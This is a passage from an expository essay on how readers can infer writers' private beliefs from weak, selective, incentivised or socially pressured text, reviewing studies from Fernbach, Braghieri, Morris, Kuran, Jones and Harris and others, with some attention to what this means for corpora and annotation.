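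Earlier experiments had also found that weak evidence can backfire, but pointed to a different cause. In 2011 the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported what they called the *weak evidence effect*. They asked people how likely it was that hybrid or electric cars would make up at least a fifth of the US fleet by 2025 (Brown University, 2011). Some people first read that a bill passed by the Senate offered buyers of these cars a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than people who hadn't read this, although a separate group judged the tax credit to be evidence in favour. NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013) describes another case, in which people rated the likelihood of a Republican victory in the 2010 House elections at 64.8 out of 100. Those who also learned that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate rated it at 56.3.

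The effect also appeared when money was at stake. Participants could take a certain $10 or gamble on getting $30 if a predicted outcome occurred, and fewer gambled after reading weak evidence that it would. Fernbach and colleagues think people who read about one cause focus on it and neglect the others. People who aren't given a cause think of their own, which is probably more convincing than a $250 tax credit.

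According to the paper, its second experiment also ruled out the pragmatic explanation, that people take weak evidence to mean nothing stronger exists. Readers who discussed the abstract online, in *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, were not persuaded. Several argued that the inference is reasonable because anyone making a claim usually gives the best evidence available. Another objected that a scientific study may offer weak evidence without trying to persuade anybody. One commenter suggested that a small tax credit is itself a sign of only token support in Congress. A reader could draw that conclusion without considering why someone had mentioned the credit.

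The two sets of experiments probably produced the same result for different reasons. One of Fernbach and colleagues' everyday scenarios asked whether milk would spoil after the fridge had been without power for 30 minutes. Nobody in that scenario is arguing a case, so neglect of other causes fits it better than suspicion does. But neglect doesn't readily explain the Stick Contest, where people who saw equally weak sticks reacted differently depending on what they thought a contestant would show. Barnett and colleagues accept that the two explanations are compatible. In *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, Bhui and Gershman offer another explanation, which depends on what people believe about the causes involved. They used the car rental company Avis's slogan that it tries harder because it is number two. When they changed what participants believed about the economic setting, the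 effectiveness of such messages changed as their Bayesian model predicted.

The pragmatic explanation is easiest to accept for letters of recommendation, because their readers know what a good one would contain. If the letter for the gifted teacher mentioned only her great taste in ties, a head teacher would conclude that the writer had nothing better to report. Hahn and colleagues modelled such faint praise by adding to Bayes' rule the assumption that good news would have appeared if there were any, which they call *epistemic closure*. The model fitted people's judgements well without any adjustable parameters. The inference also depends on what the writer knows. If a bus driver praised only the teacher's punctuality, the head teacher would not conclude that she teaches badly, because the driver has never seen her teach.

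The quality of an advocate's best argument may be better evidence of his own view than the side he argues for. A prosecutor who knows the case file and offers only a circumstantial witness probably thinks the case is weak. Strong arguments are less reliable evidence of belief, because an advocate can have excellent arguments for a claim he doubts. Barnett and colleagues point out that an advocate may also hold back his strongest arguments to look neutral when readers are unsure whether he has an agenda.

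### Selective truths

Evidence chosen by an advocate is still useful to a reader who knows how the advocate chose it. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, study *selective truth-telling*, their term for withholding crucial details while avoiding falsehoods. In their example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

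Suppose there were ten patients, and any number from none to ten was equally likely to have improved. A credulous reader who takes "some patients improved" literally rules out only zero, so on average she expects that 5.5 improved. A vigilant reader knows that the investigator would have written "most" or "all" if he honestly could, so she concludes that between one and five improved, and expects three. If a rival company had instead reported that "some patients did not improve", she would have concluded that at least half did.

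In Fang and colleagues' model, credulous readers learn quickly from a source who wants to inform them but are easy to mislead. Vigilant readers consider what else the source could have said, so they take longer to reach the truth but recover it more accurately, even from a source who only wants to persuade. Like readers of hedged claims, they also need to know which way the source leans.

People may find this kind of correction hard in practice. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, had people guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues given by sources with different intentions, and found limits in how well participants reasoned about deliberately misleading clues. But people with political opinions do not always select as ruthlessly as the investigator. Ndiaye (2026), in *Who Should Know What and Why?*, let 1,200 US adults decide whether to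 share verified immigration statistics with people who held inaccurate beliefs. They shared them more than 80% of the time. A reader who assumed that everyone with a political side hides inconvenient facts would overcorrect for most of them.

### More reasons than the claim needs

Unnecessary reasons can also reveal something about the writer. If a friend texts that she ordered a takeaway and adds four reasons, her reader may wonder why she thought she had to justify it. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues explain this in *The lady doth protest too much!* with an RSA model in which giving reasons takes effort. A writer gains little by defending an action to someone who already approves of it, so she should give reasons mainly when she expects disapproval, and the reader can infer that expectation from the reasons.

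In one study, 60 people read text conversations in which a character mentioned an action and gave either four reasons for it or none. When the action was minor, such as ordering a takeaway, the reasons made participants think she had expected a less favourable reaction, cutting the odds of a higher rating by about half. This effect disappeared when the action was important, such as moving to a new flat. But in those conversations her friend had also hinted at wanting an explanation, so the difference may be due to the hint as well as the stakes.

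The model allows for a stronger result, in which the reasons make the reader like the action less, but Pulapura and colleagues did not find this. Participants thought the reasons would help for important actions, and that for minor ones the friend would feel about the same with or without them. The ratings for minor actions would look the same whether suspicion cancelled out the persuasive effect of the reasons or reasons for a takeaway did not matter much. Since the experiment compared only four reasons with none, it could not show whether one or two would have worked best.

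The inference that did appear, that someone who gives many reasons expects disagreement, is useful but limited for a reader of a large body of text. A company that explains at length why it moved its headquarters probably expected complaints, but the explanation does not show whether the company thinks they are justified. People can also give many reasons without expecting disagreement. Some do so for everything, and two participants suggested that the character wanted to look virtuous.

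### Advice and incentives

Readers often know what an adviser stands to gain and want to know whether to take his advice. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, treat the adviser as someone who cares partly about the reader and partly about himself. *Vigilance* here means adjusting how far one believes a statement to the competence and motives of its source, and their model deals with the motives. If the reader takes action a, the adviser's joint reward is

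R_joint(a) = λ × R_reader(a) + (1 − λ) × R_writer(a).

R_reader and R_writer are what each of them gets from the action, and λ is the adviser's *benevolence*, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. He chooses what to say with probability

W(u) ∝ exp(α × Σ R_joint(a) × π(a | u)),

where π(a | u) is the chance that a naive reader would take action a after reading u, and the sum is over the possible actions. The vigilant reader uses Bayes' rule to work back from his advice to R_reader, which is how good the action would be for her.

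Suppose a man recommends a new credit card to a reader who thinks it is equally likely to be better or worse than her current card. The better card is worth 1 to her and the other 0. He can recommend either card and expects her to follow his advice. If he gets a referral bonus for the new card, the bonus is worth 1 to him. With α at 5, his recommendation should change her estimate as follows.

| Who recommends the new card | Probability that it is better, without a bonus | Probability that it is better, with a bonus |
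|---|---|---|
| A friend (λ = 0.8) | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| A stranger (λ = 0.2) | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The bonus makes the stranger's advice almost worthless, because he would have recommended the card even if it were bad. It hardly affects the friend's advice, because a friend would seldom recommend a bad card for the money. This is another example of explaining away, like the kind book reviewer, and the effect is weaker when the adviser is benevolent.

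Oktar and colleagues first tried the model on 77 people, and *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two larger experiments. In the first, 626 people judged recommendations of a credit card, a house or a medicine. The card was recommended by a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who got either no bonus or one of $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than others. They separately rated how much each adviser cared about them and how good each bonus was, and the researchers put these separate ratings into the model. Across the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, the model's predictions correlated with the average judgements at 0.96 for the card, 0.94 for the house and 0.99 for the medicine.

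Correlations between averages can make a model look better than it is, and here a much simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from his benevolence, did about as well. It explained 31.9% of the variance in individual judgements, against 31.7% for the full model, and it has no adjustable parameters where the full model has three. The full model better predicted how much less a bonus matters when the adviser is more benevolent. But the first experiment alone doesn't show that people reason as the model describes, since most of their judgements are also consistent with simply trusting friends more and salesmen less.

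The second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished the simple rule from the full model by aligning the adviser's and reader's payoffs. The adviser and the reader now split the card's referral bonus equally. In the housing version, high commissions came with houses that had to sell urgently at steep discounts, and in the medical version, companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. The simple rule still predicts that a larger incentive lowers trust, but the full model predicts that it raises trust, because a large reward for the adviser now makes it more likely that the reader will benefit too.

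People's judgements rose with the incentive, as the full model predicted. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the average judgements in all three scenarios, while the simple rule's had correlations of −0.59, −0.21 and −0.49. The researchers acknowledge that a rule which *added* the incentive would also have fitted the second experiment. No single rule of this kind fits both experiments, so people at least changed how they treated incentives when the situation changed. The instructions helped them by explaining how the payoffs were linked, and the researchers excluded 83 people who did not understand.

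The reversal comes partly from the offer itself and only partly from trust in the adviser. Half of a $1,000 bonus makes a credit card more attractive even if nobody recommends it. In the model, linking the payoffs also raises the reader's estimate of her own reward before the adviser has written anything. A participant could therefore rate the card more highly without thinking the adviser is any more honest.

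The model, since applied to language models in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), infers the quality of the thing recommended. In the experiments, it took benevolence and incentives from participants' ratings rather than inferring them from the advice. The same equations could in principle infer the adviser's benevolence when the quality is already known. If the reader knows that the new card is worse, and thinks a man with a bonus is equally likely to have a λ of 0.2 or 0.8, his recommendation raises the probability that he is the selfish type to 0.95.

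If she knows that the card is better, his recommendation reveals nothing about his benevolence. A selfish man recommends it for the bonus and a kind one mostly for her sake, and in the example both do so with probability 0.99. More generally, when the adviser and the recipient gain from the same choice, the advice is safer to follow but weaker evidence of what the adviser values, because he would give it whether he cared about his own payoff or the recipient's. Advice is most revealing when it goes against somebody's interests, as when a salesman tells a customer to buy the cheaper model.

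### Whether advocates persuade themselves

In these models, the writer's belief is fixed before he starts to write. If arguing for a position changes what he believes, his text becomes better evidence of what he believes afterwards and worse evidence of what he would have believed if he hadn't argued for it.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that the prospect of persuading someone is enough to change what people believe. In an experiment described on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2020), people took an intellectual test and then bet on how well they had done, so reporting a false belief could lose them money. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others became more confident in their performance. Greater confidence also made people more persuasive.

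Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, looked for the same thing at international debating competitions, where the organizers randomly assign experienced debaters to one side of a topical motion. Any systematic difference in belief between the two sides must therefore come from the assignment. Debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had to argue, and their confidence in that side increased. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after debaters had spent an hour hearing arguments from both sides, and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

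People can change their factual beliefs without changing their values. A debater who argues for a carbon tax might come to think it would cut emissions more than he had supposed, while caring about emissions as much as before. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier working paper from the project, also reported a shift in attitudes, which the researchers measured by people's willingness to donate to causes in line with their side. The 2022 paper's summary of findings mentions factual beliefs and confidence but not donations, so the evidence that debaters' values changed seems weaker.

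Psychologists have studied the same question for decades by having students write essays against their own opinions. According to the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, people dislike holding conflicting thoughts, so a student who freely writes in favour of something she opposes should change her mind to fit the essay, while a student who had to write it can blame the experimenter. A well-known 1983 experiment with only ten people in each condition supported this.

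*Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a much larger test, which recruited 4,898 people across 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the laboratories told students that their university was considering higher tuition fees. Some students had to write an essay in favour, others were asked to but could refuse, and a third group wrote on a neutral subject. Those who could refuse ended up no more favourable to higher fees than those who could not, but both groups were less opposed than the students who had written the neutral essay.

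Critics replied that the students who had to write had still felt fairly free, so the comparison between the two groups was too weak. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) concede that these students reported more freedom than in most earlier studies, but answer that nine earlier studies had found the expected effect with even higher levels of perceived freedom. A reanalysis by other critics found that, among students who wrote in favour of higher fees, those who felt freer had changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues warn that strong opinions could produce the same pattern, because students who held them may have been less likely to change their minds and may also have felt less free when writing the essay.

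This dispute over why attitudes shift matters less to a reader than the shift itself, which appeared whether or not students had a choice. Writing the essay may have made them think of good arguments for higher fees. Some of the change may also have been only in what they reported, because they answered a questionnaire and, unlike the debaters, had no money at stake. The average attitude was still only "less negative" than in the neutral group. Readers of assigned essays tend to forget that these essays argued for something their writers had mostly opposed.

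An advocate may sincerely believe a claim partly because he was assigned or paid to argue it. A lawyer who is asked whether he believes his own brief may honestly say yes, but his answer would not show what he would have believed if the other side had hired him.

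## Writing under the eyes of others

An advocate distorts what he writes because he wants his readers to do something, while other writers only want their readers to think well of them. The model of polite speech has a separate term for this wish, called *social image concern*, but it covers only one speaker and one listener. The wish matters more when many people will read the words and everyone knows which answers win approval. It makes a writer's statements less accurate, though not always less informative.

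### When exaggeration does no harm

The average size of a distortion does not show how much information readers lose. Suppose students rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they agree that their university should make training on sexual harassment compulsory, and agreeing is the popular answer. If every student adds 2 points to her real opinion, a reader who knows this can subtract 2 and recover it. If instead half the students add 4 points and the other half add nothing, the average answer is still 2 points too high, but a stated 7 may come from a frank student who thinks 7 or an anxious one who thinks 3. If the two are equally common, the reader has only an even chance of guessing which one gave the answer.

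Low answers are easier to trust than high ones, as with polite remarks. An anxious student never states less than 4, so an answer of 2 is accurate, but an answer of 10 is ambiguous even when everyone exaggerates equally.

The economist Luca Braghieri builds this argument into a formal model. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, treats a public statement as a signal that is costly to falsify. Let s be a student's private opinion and x the opinion she states. Her utility is

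U(x; s, k) = k × e × E(s | x) − c(x, s).

E(s | x) is the average opinion readers will attribute to someone who states x, and the model assumes they admire higher opinions more. The lying cost c(x, s) is zero for a truthful answer and grows with the distance from the truth. k is how much the student cares about her image. The exposure of the setting, e, is the sensitivity of the topic multiplied by the share of her usual audience who will learn what she said. Readers know how students choose their answers, so they use Bayes' rule to infer s from x rather than taking x at face value.

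Braghieri proves that all students tell the truth below some level of exposure, and that above it some misstate their opinions, always in the approved direction. If all students have the same k and there is room at the top of the scale, they can all exaggerate and readers can still recover every opinion. If k varies enough from student to student, readers lose information whenever students misstate their opinions, because they cannot tell frank students from anxious ones. He calls this *scrambling*. In *pooling*, by contrast, people with different opinions give the same approved answer, as happens at the top of the scale.

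The harmless kind of exaggeration fails a standard test of which outcomes are plausible in such models, unless some readers take statements at face value. The model also assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Braghieri shows that if people mean different things by the same number, social pressure could even make their answers *more* informative, though his proof relies on a rather contrived case. The theory therefore allows anything from a gain in information to a total loss, and only data can show which occurs.

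### An experiment on two campuses

Braghieri ran his experiment with 1,699 undergraduates at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses, in three waves between 2019 and 2023. Each student first decided how much of a possible $100 prize to give to a charity. He then promised a random half of the students complete anonymity. He told the others that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and that they did not need to give their names because the laboratory already had them. In the last wave, these students also saw their own names on the screen.

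All the students then rated statements about sensitive subjects, such as reparations for slavery and the removal of Confederate statues. They also rated statements about subjects on which neither answer was clearly more acceptable, such as whether to abolish the one-cent coin.

Braghieri's 2021 draft covers the first wave. When students expected an audience, their answers to the sensitive statements were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the socially acceptable end, or about half a point on the scale. Their other answers did not shift. With all three waves combined, the effect was about half as large, between 0.12 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on which sensitive statement Braghieri left out of the average. Answers to each of the eight sensitive statements common to all waves shifted toward the socially acceptable end, by 0.11 to 0.33 points.

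In the first wave, students also wrote in their own words about whether students may disrupt a controversial speaker's lecture. These answers are closer to the text in a corpus. About 30% of the anonymous students found disruption acceptable, compared with about 40% of those who expected an audience. Anonymous answers were five times as likely to contain the phrase "freedom of speech". Expecting an audience seems to have changed the reasons students mentioned as well as the side they took.

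Braghieri wanted to measure how much a reader could still learn from the public answers. He could not observe private opinions, so he compared the answers with facts that the promised audience could not have affected: the students' political identity and donations, both recorded beforehand, and, in the first wave, their support for an anonymous petition two weeks later. He measured the link by *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the draft, the answers of students who expected an audience carried 25 to 50% less information about these facts than anonymous answers did. Orlando gives the figure for the published article as 30 to 50% in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Braghieri's university. Even a reader who understands the distortion perfectly cannot recover the lost information, because mutual information counts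 everything that anyone could extract from the answers.

The public answers were still quite informative. In the last wave, Braghieri used the answers to sensitive questions to estimate how likely each student was to be a Democrat. Given one Democrat and one other student, these estimates ranked the Democrat higher 82% of the time when the answers were anonymous and 75% of the time when they were public. The figures for distinguishing donors from non-donors were 83% and 73%. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

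The average shift was therefore about a fifth of a point on an eleven-point scale, yet a third or more of the information was lost. Scrambling would produce this pattern, and the draft attributes most of the loss to it. But Braghieri measured information about party and donations. Extending the result to private opinions requires the further assumption that, among students who hold the same opinion, party is unrelated to concern for image. This may be false on a liberal campus, where a Republican who opposes reparations may worry more about saying so than a Democrat who opposes them.

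Independents and Republicans shifted more than Democrats, and in the first wave moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals. Democrats had less room to move, since their anonymous ratings of a rule that professors must use students' preferred pronouns, for example, averaged 8.3, against 6.0 among the other students. Braghieri concluded that this probably did not explain the whole difference, because the gap between the parties' shifts was no larger on the statements where more Democrats had reached the top of the scale. In the first wave, the gap in opinion between liberals and everyone else was a third narrower in the public answers than in the anonymous ones, so taking the public answers at face value would have understated the disagreement on campus.

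### Whether readers correct for it

Real readers may extract less information than the ideal reader could. In 2020, Braghieri showed other Santa Barbara students the public answers, explained both sets of instructions, and paid them for accurate guesses about the anonymous answers. About 74% of their guesses were in the right direction, and on average their estimates of the size of the shift were close.

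They were much worse at judging *who* had shifted. Only 46% said moderates and conservatives had shifted more than liberals, while 36% said the opposite. About 70% thought white students had shifted more than others, although the data showed no significant difference by race. More than 60% overestimated how many of these questions they had got right. Because they did not realize how many conservatives had shifted, they took public agreement with a liberal statement as a much stronger sign of liberal politics than it was.

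Unlike ordinary readers, these students had instructions that drew their attention to the audience and two worked examples of how public and anonymous answers compared. Braghieri removed the examples in a later version with 656 students, who then overestimated the distortion. Orlando reports that when nothing prompted students to think about social image, they tended to take their peers' public statements as authentic. It seems readers can ignore the distortion or overcorrect for it, depending on what somebody has just pointed out to them.

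*Inference from Biased Polls* (Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023) found a similar weakness by comparing what people claimed they would do with what others did when the choice was real. In one group, 75% said they would give $1 to a children's hospital, but only 62% of another group gave a real dollar. Readers who had to predict the real choices were suitably sceptical overall, but they discounted claims about the most distorted choices no more than the rest. They also gave no extra weight to unflattering claims, which deserve it for the same reason that a stated 2 deserved trust in the example of the anxious students. Readers apparently did not think to consider how admirable each choice looked, although that knowledge was available, since 39 people from the same university had rated the choices this way and their ratings predicted the exaggeration well.

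Readers may find it easier to allow for strong social pressure than for weak pressure. In two online discussion experiments, *Deliberative Discourse and Information Transmission Under Social Pressure* (2024) found, contrary to expectation, that observers judged private opinions most accurately when the social incentives were strongest. When the incentives were weakest, people held back for other reasons, such as having nothing original to add, and observers were worse at allowing for these. This fits Braghieri's finding that readers are better at noticing distortion when its cause is easy to see.

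### Advisers with a reputation to protect

In Braghieri's model, people want readers to think they hold a popular opinion. Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) shows that the fear of looking biased can silence even an unbiased adviser who wants what her reader wants.

Suppose a researcher has to tell a city council whether a bilingual teaching programme works. The council at first thinks the programme is equally likely to work or fail. It also suspects that one researcher in five is hostile to immigrants and would recommend ending the programme whatever the evidence. If unbiased researchers report honestly, a recommendation to end the programme raises the probability that its author is hostile from 0.20 to 0.33, while a recommendation to keep it lowers that probability to zero. An unbiased researcher who is worried enough about seeming hostile to immigrants will therefore recommend keeping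 a programme that she knows has failed.

Her caution makes recommending closure riskier for others. Once unbiased researchers stop recommending it, only hostile ones do, and the recommendation becomes proof of hostility. Hostile researchers who care about their reputations then have reason to stop as well. In the end everyone recommends keeping the programme, so the council learns nothing about it from their advice. Morris proves that advice conveys no information when the adviser cares enough about her reputation.

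This can happen even if the adviser is not vain. In a version of the model with repeated advice, she protects her reputation only because she wants the council to believe her next time. If she misreports, she may be sacrificing this year's pupils for the sake of later ones, though a reader who discovered the misreport might conclude that she cared more about her standing than about the pupils.

Advisers also want to look well informed, and this can distort their reports even when they have no political motive. Suppose a forecaster works where it rains one day in ten, and her instruments are right 70% of the time. When they indicate rain, the chance of rain is only 21%. If she wants listeners to remember her as accurate, she should say "dry" and withhold the reading. Where it rains on half of all days, the same reading makes rain 70% likely, and she can safely report it.

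Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested in a laboratory how concern for reputation affects honest reporting. Evaluators judged reporters by comparing each report with what actually happened. As the theory predicts, reporters told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain. But a large fraction of reports were truthful even when a false one would have served the reporter better. Evaluators also mistakenly behaved as if every accurate report were truthful, which reduced the gain from misreporting.

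This is somewhat reassuring for readers of real texts, because a model that includes only self-interest will predict too many lies. Braghieri's lying cost is one way to represent the difference between predicted and actual lying. But participants in laboratory experiments risk much less than a researcher whose colleagues may decide that she is a bigot.

### Opinions that never reach the page

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran gave the name *preference falsification* to misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. He used it to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including their opponents. Many people who privately disliked their government supported it in public, so they couldn't tell how many others felt the same way. A system trained on what those citizens published in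 1988 would have found a great deal of support for their governments.

People under pressure can also stay silent. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued in the 1970s that people who think their view is unpopular tend to keep quiet, which makes the view look even less popular and silences more of the people who hold it. *Political Correctness and Elite Prestige* (Hauk and Ortega, 2023) models a similar process, in which people are less likely to voice unorthodox views when their peers hold back and when the elite associated with the orthodox view has prestige.

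Silence can make a corpus misleading even when nobody falsifies their opinion. Suppose 1,000 people are evenly divided over a proposal, and 60% of supporters but only 20% of opponents post their sincere opinion. The corpus then holds 300 posts in favour and 100 against, so 75% of posts support the proposal although only half the people do. Even a perfect detector of insincerity would not reveal this error. Someone who knew both posting rates could correct it by giving each opposing post three times the weight of a supporting one. If no opponents post, there are no opposing posts to reweight, and a reader could not tell from the corpus that anyone opposes the proposal.

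*Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025) reports both responses in two online experiments with 3,152 people in the United States. Participants said how far they agreed that trans women should be allowed to compete in women's sports, and that many people are too sensitive about race. The researchers then asked whether they might post each answer on a public Twitter page under the participant's name. The researchers did not expect to obtain the names, but participants learned this only afterwards.

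People with progressive views were more willing to publish. The difference was largest among Democrats and Independents and smallest among Republicans. Some participants in the first experiment gave their opinions knowing they might be published, and their answers were more left-leaning on average, mainly because Independents changed theirs. A corpus of the published answers would therefore have leaned left, both because some conservatives chose not to publish and because some people who might have given conservative answers moved towards the centre or left. The direction of the bias depends on the time and place. Morales and Samahita stress that social media norms tended to be liberal during their experiments, and a forum with conservative norms could well produce the opposite bias.

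Reading about people who had lost their jobs over social media posts made participants only slightly less willing to publish, and the effect was not statistically significant. Being told that many earlier participants had agreed to publish made them more willing, even though they did not learn what those participants thought. This is consistent with the idea that people become more reluctant to speak when others stay silent. However, the page was new and obscure, so people are probably more afraid than the experiment suggests when their own followers and employers are reading.

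Some of that fear is mistaken. *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people expected their political allies to judge them more harshly than those allies would have. The fear tends to make people hide a change of mind. A reader of such a writer's old posts will then find her former opinion and no sign that she has dropped it.

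### Public posts and published transcripts

Surveys ask people for opinions they might never have volunteered. Angeli and Lowe (2022), in *Virtue Signals*, studied posts that people had chosen to write. They collected the tweets of 18,514 non-Black American academics and found that 62% had tweeted in support of racial justice. They then emailed 11,450 academics under the names of invented students who wanted to meet about graduate study. Half of the students had distinctively Black names and half had distinctively white ones.

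Academics who had never tweeted about racial justice were 5.3 percentage points less likely to accept a meeting with a Black student than with a white one, while those who had were 1.9 points more likely. This difference remained after Angeli and Lowe controlled for political views, department and how much each person tweeted. Accepting a meeting could be a way to look good, but the academics who tweeted about racial justice also favoured students who were the first in their family to attend college, which is much harder for onlookers to see.

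The tweets were informative only when the pressure to write them was modest. Just after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, when academics were under strong pressure to speak out, tweeting about racial justice barely predicted how a person would treat a Black student. Tweets from some months later predicted it well. Retweets, which draw less attention to the person who posts them, were informative, while original tweets added no information once Angeli and Lowe accounted for retweets. They acknowledge that each comparison has weaknesses, but together the comparisons support Braghieri's conclusion outside a survey. A system that gave every supportive tweet the same weight would misjudge many people who tweeted only in June 2020. About half of the 1,752 graduate students in a further survey made the opposite mistake and believed the tweets were almost uninformative.

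A change at the US Federal Reserve shows what happens when people gain an audience while doing the same job. In 1993, members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, learned that staff had kept verbatim transcripts of their meetings. The members had thought staff erased the recordings after using them to write the minutes. The Fed soon agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay.

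Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software that sorts speech by topic to compare the meetings before and after. Because the economy had changed too, they looked at how newer members changed relative to experienced ones, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation still to make. When the committee reviewed the economy, newcomers began to cover more topics and cite more figures, which suggests they prepared more carefully. When it then debated interest rates, they joined in less and kept to fewer topics, which suggests they had become warier of disagreeing. Hansen and colleagues also measured how much each member influenced what others went on to talk about, and concluded that the benefit of preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

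That conclusion concerns the quality of the committee's discussion. The net effect could easily be worse for someone trying to infer what a newcomer privately believed. The later transcripts contain more of the evidence she had gathered about the economy but fewer of the objections she would once have raised on the spot, and a speaker who prepares has time to decide what to leave out.

Reputation may not be the only reason experienced members reacted less. In *Taking others for granted*, Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg propose that people weigh their own gains and other people's against the gap between what an observer will believe about them and what they want her to believe. A sacrifice is not worth making if it cannot narrow that gap, either because the observer already thinks well of them or because she has made up her mind.

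In a test of this idea, 99 people played a game in which delivering an item for another character made them late for a meeting. Participants delivered it about 50% of the time when the character already trusted them and 77% of the time when the character distrusted them. They delivered it 79% of the time to characters whose opinions changed easily and 63% of the time to those whose opinions never changed. The errands were imaginary and no money was at stake, so applying the results to writing is a guess. But if writers behave the same way, a letter to a loyal friend or a sworn enemy may be franker than one to a stranger who is still forming an opinion of the writer.

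## How well human readers judge a writer's view

Software that detects opinions in text learns from examples labeled with the right answer, usually by people who did not write the text. Li and colleagues point out that researchers treat these *third-party annotations* as the gold standard for detecting emotion, sarcasm, ideology and stance. That is reasonable for judging how a text strikes its readers, such as whether a comment is offensive, but using the annotations to judge what the writer thinks assumes that readers can tell.

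If annotators can't judge writers' views accurately, software trained on their labels learns their mistakes, and a test that uses the same kind of labels counts those mistakes as correct. Suppose annotators misjudge three writers in ten. Software that copied them perfectly would score 100% on such a test, while software that was right about every writer would score 70%.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, avoided this by testing models trained on observers' labels against speakers' own reports of how they felt. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the models scored about 0.3 for how pleasant a feeling was and about 0 for how calm or excited the speaker felt. The score for pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers talked about something personally significant. Observers' labels may therefore be a fair guide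 to speakers' feelings only when the speakers care about their subject.

Readers might do better if they knew what pressure the writer was under. When researchers told students about the audience and had them forecast their peers' private answers, the students mostly got the direction of the distortion right. Psychologists have given readers an even plainer warning by telling them that someone else chose which side the writer argued.

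### Essays written to order

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, presented as another student's answer to an exam question, and asked what its writer really thought. The question, printed above the essay, required a defence of Castro's Cuba, required a criticism of it, or left the choice to the writer. The students then guessed how the writer would respond to ten statements about Cuba, and their guesses gave a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

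A second experiment presented a similar essay as the opening of a college debate, on the assumption that students know debaters often argue for things they don't believe. Half a century later, *Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes* (Nalipay, 2017) repeated the first experiment with 145 students in the Philippines, using a new and controversial law on reproductive health as the topic. The table gives the average opinion that readers attributed to the writer.

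| Experiment | Chose to argue for | Chose to argue against | Told to argue for | Told to argue against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Harris, exam essay | 59.6 | 17.4 | 44.1 | 22.9 |
| Jones and Harris, debate | 57.7 | 22.9 | 41.3 | 23.7 |
| Nalipay, class assignment | 54.0 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 31.5 |

Jones and Harris's readers made some allowance for writers having been told which side to argue. The views they attributed to writers on the two sides differed by 42 points when the writers had chosen their side and by 21 when they had not. Nalipay's readers made no significant allowance, although they showed that they understood what the writer had to do.

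Inattention does not explain the American results either. Readers of the assigned pro-Castro debate speech recognized that the writer had little choice, rating the writer's freedom at 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Jones and Harris also wondered whether readers gave the writer credit for thinking of the arguments, so in a third experiment, on racial segregation, students heard the speaker receive a ready-made list of arguments before he recorded his speech. They still rated a northerner told to oppose segregation 30 points more opposed to it than one told to defend it, on a scale from 15 to 105.

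A much larger study, *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), leaves little doubt that readers tend to attribute an assigned essay's position to its writer. Its 7,197 participants judged the view of someone assigned to write an essay on the death penalty, on a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour). The average rating was 10.98 when the essay supported the death penalty and 4.45 when it opposed it. The gap was wider among participants who found the essay more persuasive, so readers are especially likely to think that a skilled advocate believes the assigned position.

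Readers differ more in their judgments when the evidence conflicts, which averages don't show. In the first experiment, the hardest case was the pro-Castro essay written to order, because few American students supported Castro but this one had written in his favour. The readers' estimates had a standard deviation of 12 points, against about 4 or less in the other three conditions. Some readers seem to have relied on their own views. In the debate version, the correlation between a reader's opinion of Castro and the opinion she attributed to the writer was 0.93. Only seven people read that version, so the exact figure means little, and the correlation disappeared among eight others who first had to write a pro-Castro speech themselves. But if the pattern is general, annotators' politics will affect their labels most when the text is least clear.

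Readers were more discerning when a writer argued his assigned side half-heartedly, which they took as a sign that he opposed it. In the second experiment, some students read a speech that balanced arguments for and against Castro. Two groups who believed the writer had been told to attack Castro rated the writer as more pro-Castro (42.0 and 39.3) than a third group who believed he had been told to defend Castro (33.0). With seven to nine readers in each group, the difference only just reached statistical significance.

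### Whether the readers made a mistake

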